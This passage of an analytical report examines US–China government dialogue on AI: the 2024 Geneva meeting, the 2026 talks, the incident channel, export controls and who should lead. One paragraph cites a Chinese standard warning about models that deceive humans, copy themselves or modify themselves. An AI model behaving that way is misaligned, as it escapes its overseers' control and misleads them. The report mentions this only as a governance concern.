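It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, so the two governments may regard talks around the summit as that exchange. But no separate session was publicly known by early December. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for November, without saying that it had happened. He thought the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only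 after something has gone wrong.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the issues left for that meeting, and mentions no plan for AI talks. The United States is an unlikely host for wider AI negotiations because, as Stan reports, it has asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

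### Whether the 2026 talks continue the Geneva dialogue

The format changed a good deal between the two sets of talks.

| | Geneva meeting, 2024 | Talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders | Officials from the NSC and the State Department | The treasury secretary, with the trade representative |
| Chinese leaders | A department head from the foreign ministry | A vice-premier, with a trade negotiator |
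| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Trade consultations, followed by presidential summits |
| Agenda | AI risks, global governance and other concerns | Alerts about serious incidents, then model testing and human control |
| Export controls | China complained about them, and Washington would not negotiate | Excluded, according to Greer |
| Output | Two separate readouts | A standing dialogue, an incident channel and a reported understanding on military AI |

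The officials of 2026 were more senior and had a narrower task, which probably helped them agree on something. They also reported to presidents who met three times between May and November and wanted results to announce at each summit. But because AI is now part of the trade talks, the AI dialogue could stop if the tariff truce collapses.

A lack of technical knowledge is another possible weakness. China sent its internet regulator and its science ministry to Geneva, whereas the four officials Stanciuc names in New York all deal with economic policy or trade. They could agree that an alert channel should exist, but defining an AI incident will take people who understand the systems. Bessent had also publicly differed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, so Beijing could not necessarily infer US chip policy from an American promise made in the AI dialogue.

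Washington treats the dialogue as new. The White House said the two countries had "established" it in September, and the Reuters report of Bessent's November speech also calls it new. China's position is less consistent. Its list of summit results refers to "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which suggests a fresh start. But two days later, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said China was willing to "maintain" exchanges through channels including "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", the name Beijing gave the Geneva meeting. The commerce ministry's phrase fits either reading, because a session can be the first under the trade consultation mechanism without being the first overall.

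These word choices may reflect who runs the talks. China's foreign ministry chaired its side in Geneva and has an interest in presenting the dialogue as continuous, while Trump's officials have little reason to share credit with Biden's. The practical evidence favours Washington's description. The leaders, channel and agenda of the 2026 talks are all different, and neither government has cited anything decided in Geneva as their basis. The subject carried over, as did the disputes about chips and the role of the UN.

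## Whether the meeting was worth holding

The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, so even its defenders make modest claims for it. Sullivan, whose staff helped to lead the American delegation, concedes that it had no significant results. He still considers it "an important step" that the two governments met at all, and says they identified areas of risk that needed more work, though he does not name them. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) quotes Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington as saying that the meeting had opened a channel both countries would need for a long time. Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, thought the meeting set a useful precedent at a tense moment.

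Ryan Hass, a former American official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, is much harsher. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded on 1 July, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He objects to how the governments ran it, but he wants them to hold more such meetings.

Some defenders credit the meeting with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, writes in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the Geneva dialogue "produced" it. The article offers no evidence for this, and by Sullivan's dates, negotiations over the statement had started months before the meeting. The two governments also had a more direct route to the statement, a working group on nuclear command and control that they launched in 2024, which the former American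 diplomat Jay Kimmel mentions in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the AI talks modest and the Lima statement the most significant of them.

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former board member of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, as quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. This test doesn't depend on anyone's account of the day. By this test, the meeting failed for 28 months, and it passes now only if the talks of 2026 count as a continuation. The test is hard on the delegates, though, because a change of president and a trade war can end a dialogue that was going well.

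Others value such talks for what the US government learns from them. According to Chow, Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talking gives the United States "visibility" into where China is going with AI and where it has failed. The Americans did learn in Geneva that the Chinese delegates regarded runaway AI as remote and export controls as urgent. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities well enough to exploit them, which gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

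Chinese commentators blamed American policy for the poor prospects. The day after the meeting, Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that the restrictions showed American hardliners would not change their attitude, although China still hoped to cooperate. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called in September 2026 for the two countries to slow AI development together, many in China were still suspicious and saw the call as an attempt to protect the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

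American sceptics worry that the United States could lose that lead through talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that talks can drift into binding limits. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the agreed limits, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing a ban on them. Cheating on an AI treaty would be even harder to detect, so the institute recommends holding talks without signing anything.

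Blumenthal and R Street were discussing the 2026 talks. The Geneva meeting carried little of either risk, because the delegates signed nothing and the Americans had already ruled out joint research. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, made a milder objection at the time in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). She would judge success by whether the United States innovates faster and sets the rules with its allies, whatever happens at meetings.

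### Keeping AI risk apart from chips

The delegates in Geneva did not keep AI risk separate from the wider US–China relationship. Besides complaining about export controls, the Chinese side proposed joint AI research and development projects, according to China-US Focus. Harjani concluded a week later that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the state of that relationship.

Past events support his view. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The new incident channel could fail in the same way.

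MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think better-designed talks would help. They would keep export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would stop treating the talks as a negotiation. Each government would test and restrain its own models for its own reasons, and the two would compare methods, an approach Matt Sheehan calls "parallel". Since neither government would be offering a concession, neither could demand chips in return. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as an example to follow, because neither president made his policy conditional on the other's.

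A weakness of this proposal is that Washington can decide only what it will bargain over, not what Beijing brings up. It had declared its controls non-negotiable before the Geneva meeting, and the Chinese delegates raised them anyway.

American experts also disagree about whether pressure over chips helps the talks. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. He wants a narrow dialogue on safety combined with the tightest possible export controls, to give China a reason to change its mind. Bessent has also claimed that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

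The analyst Paul Triolo replies that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* presents his view alongside that of the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Singer rejects any such trade, but Mallaby argues that the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI, so Washington would be giving up less than it thinks.

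Events in 2026 give some support to those who would keep AI talks separate from chip controls. The two governments agreed on the incident channel after Greer had excluded chip controls from the AI talks, and in November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened those controls. However, the governments may have left chips off the AI agenda partly because they were dealing with them elsewhere. Greer said the controls were not a major topic at the May summit in Beijing, yet Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China within days of the summit, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

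A sharp new restriction with no accompanying concession would better test whether the two governments can separate the subjects. If China kept attending technical sessions and answering the incident channel, that would show they can, but if it suspended both, Harjani would be right.

### Whether the two governments share enough concerns

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, the month before the Geneva meeting, and finished analysing them in June. About two thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the sample included government policies, corporate white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models.

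Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or governance approach it discussed. For each category, two of them independently graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, then settled disagreements by discussion.

They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Agreement was strong on transparency, for example. Under both an American risk management framework and a Chinese safety standard, users should have information about the system they are using. The documents also had much in common on reliability, on involving many kinds of organisation in governance, and on using AI to improve safety.

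The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. This makes the overlap harder to dismiss as diplomatic courtesy. But the grades are judgements, and the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they applied the labels. An important American source was also Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. And a shared concern doesn't necessarily call for diplomacy, since two governments that both want reliable chatbots can each regulate their own.

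The difficulty in Geneva was over extreme risks, but *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) documents concern about them in both countries. One Chinese standard calls for companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection cannot show how common the concern was, but it does show that some Chinese scientists and standards bodies took seriously what the delegates reportedly dismissed as academic. The Chinese texts also treat material that challenges Communist Party rule as a security risk, which American officials would not accept as part of AI safety.

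The overlap in experts' views has probably grown since then. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the lab's results similar to his company's. Three American policy researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, returned from an unofficial trip to China convinced that there was a basis for structured talks on loss of control (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing and incidents, but says China would not accept rules for assessing risk set by the United States alone.

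People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in track II dialogues, which are talks between people who do not represent their governments, to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5. They scored each topic for its value in reducing serious risks and for the chance that official talks would make progress on it. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance:

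- nuclear risk;
- using new AI models to find and close security flaws in open-source software.

The track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, nuclear risk again ranked near the top, along with the danger that AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Thirteen people, found through Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, are too few for the individual scores to mean much. The gap between the groups is more informative, because it suggests that governments can do less than agreement among experts implies. Kimmel adds that people can use the same words for different aims. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

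Senior officials in both countries have also played down the dangers that worry their experts. Seth reports that in June 2026 Bessent said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and the same day China's foreign ministry called the American debate about AI risk "fear-mongering".

The incident channel could show how much the two governments have in common, because they would first have to agree in writing on which events to report. A report from either government about an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies would be stronger evidence.

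### Who should lead the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure in Geneva on a "mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials, which pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. R Street Institute also complains that Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers. But the White House statement shows that China also sent technical agencies and that both leaders of the American delegation were policy officials. The critics could still be right about who did most of the talking, since China's foreign ministry led its delegation.

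Hass's explanation, poor preparation, fits the evidence at least as well. He says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. More engineers would not have fixed this, because the agenda China published was still open-ended after months of preparation and let its delegates raise export controls whatever their expertise.

R Street also objects to economic officials leading the 2026 talks. It argues that the US Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety" and might agree to commitments because they look good at a summit. The argument for these officials is that they have authority. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that approval from the top in Beijing matters even if the talks start small, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander want senior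 officials to lead the talks and specialists from the relevant agencies to meet regularly.

Track II dialogues have more experience with such detailed work. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019, and *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (Tech Policy Press) credits it with helping to prepare the ground for the Geneva meeting. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that another group met in Thailand around the time of the Geneva meeting to discuss military AI. According to China-US Focus, experts in such talks have clarified terms, studied past cases and simulated conflicts involving AI.

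R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says its members can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown, and have time for long discussions and studies that serving officials cannot fit in. Hass, drawing on the same dialogue, describes progress as "jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. If government talks work the same way, a disappointing first meeting was a reason to hold a second one soon.

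Sullivan values these unofficial talks but says they cannot replace direct contact between governments. Even if the participants agree on what a dangerous AI incident is, they cannot oblige either government to report one.

The work on the incident channel should show whether economic or technical officials matter more. Bessent and He Lifeng may be able to settle who calls whom, about what and how quickly, with only their own economic staff. If they make only general promises until technical agencies join, the critics of the Geneva delegations will have been right about the need for technical expertise, even if they were wrong about who attended.
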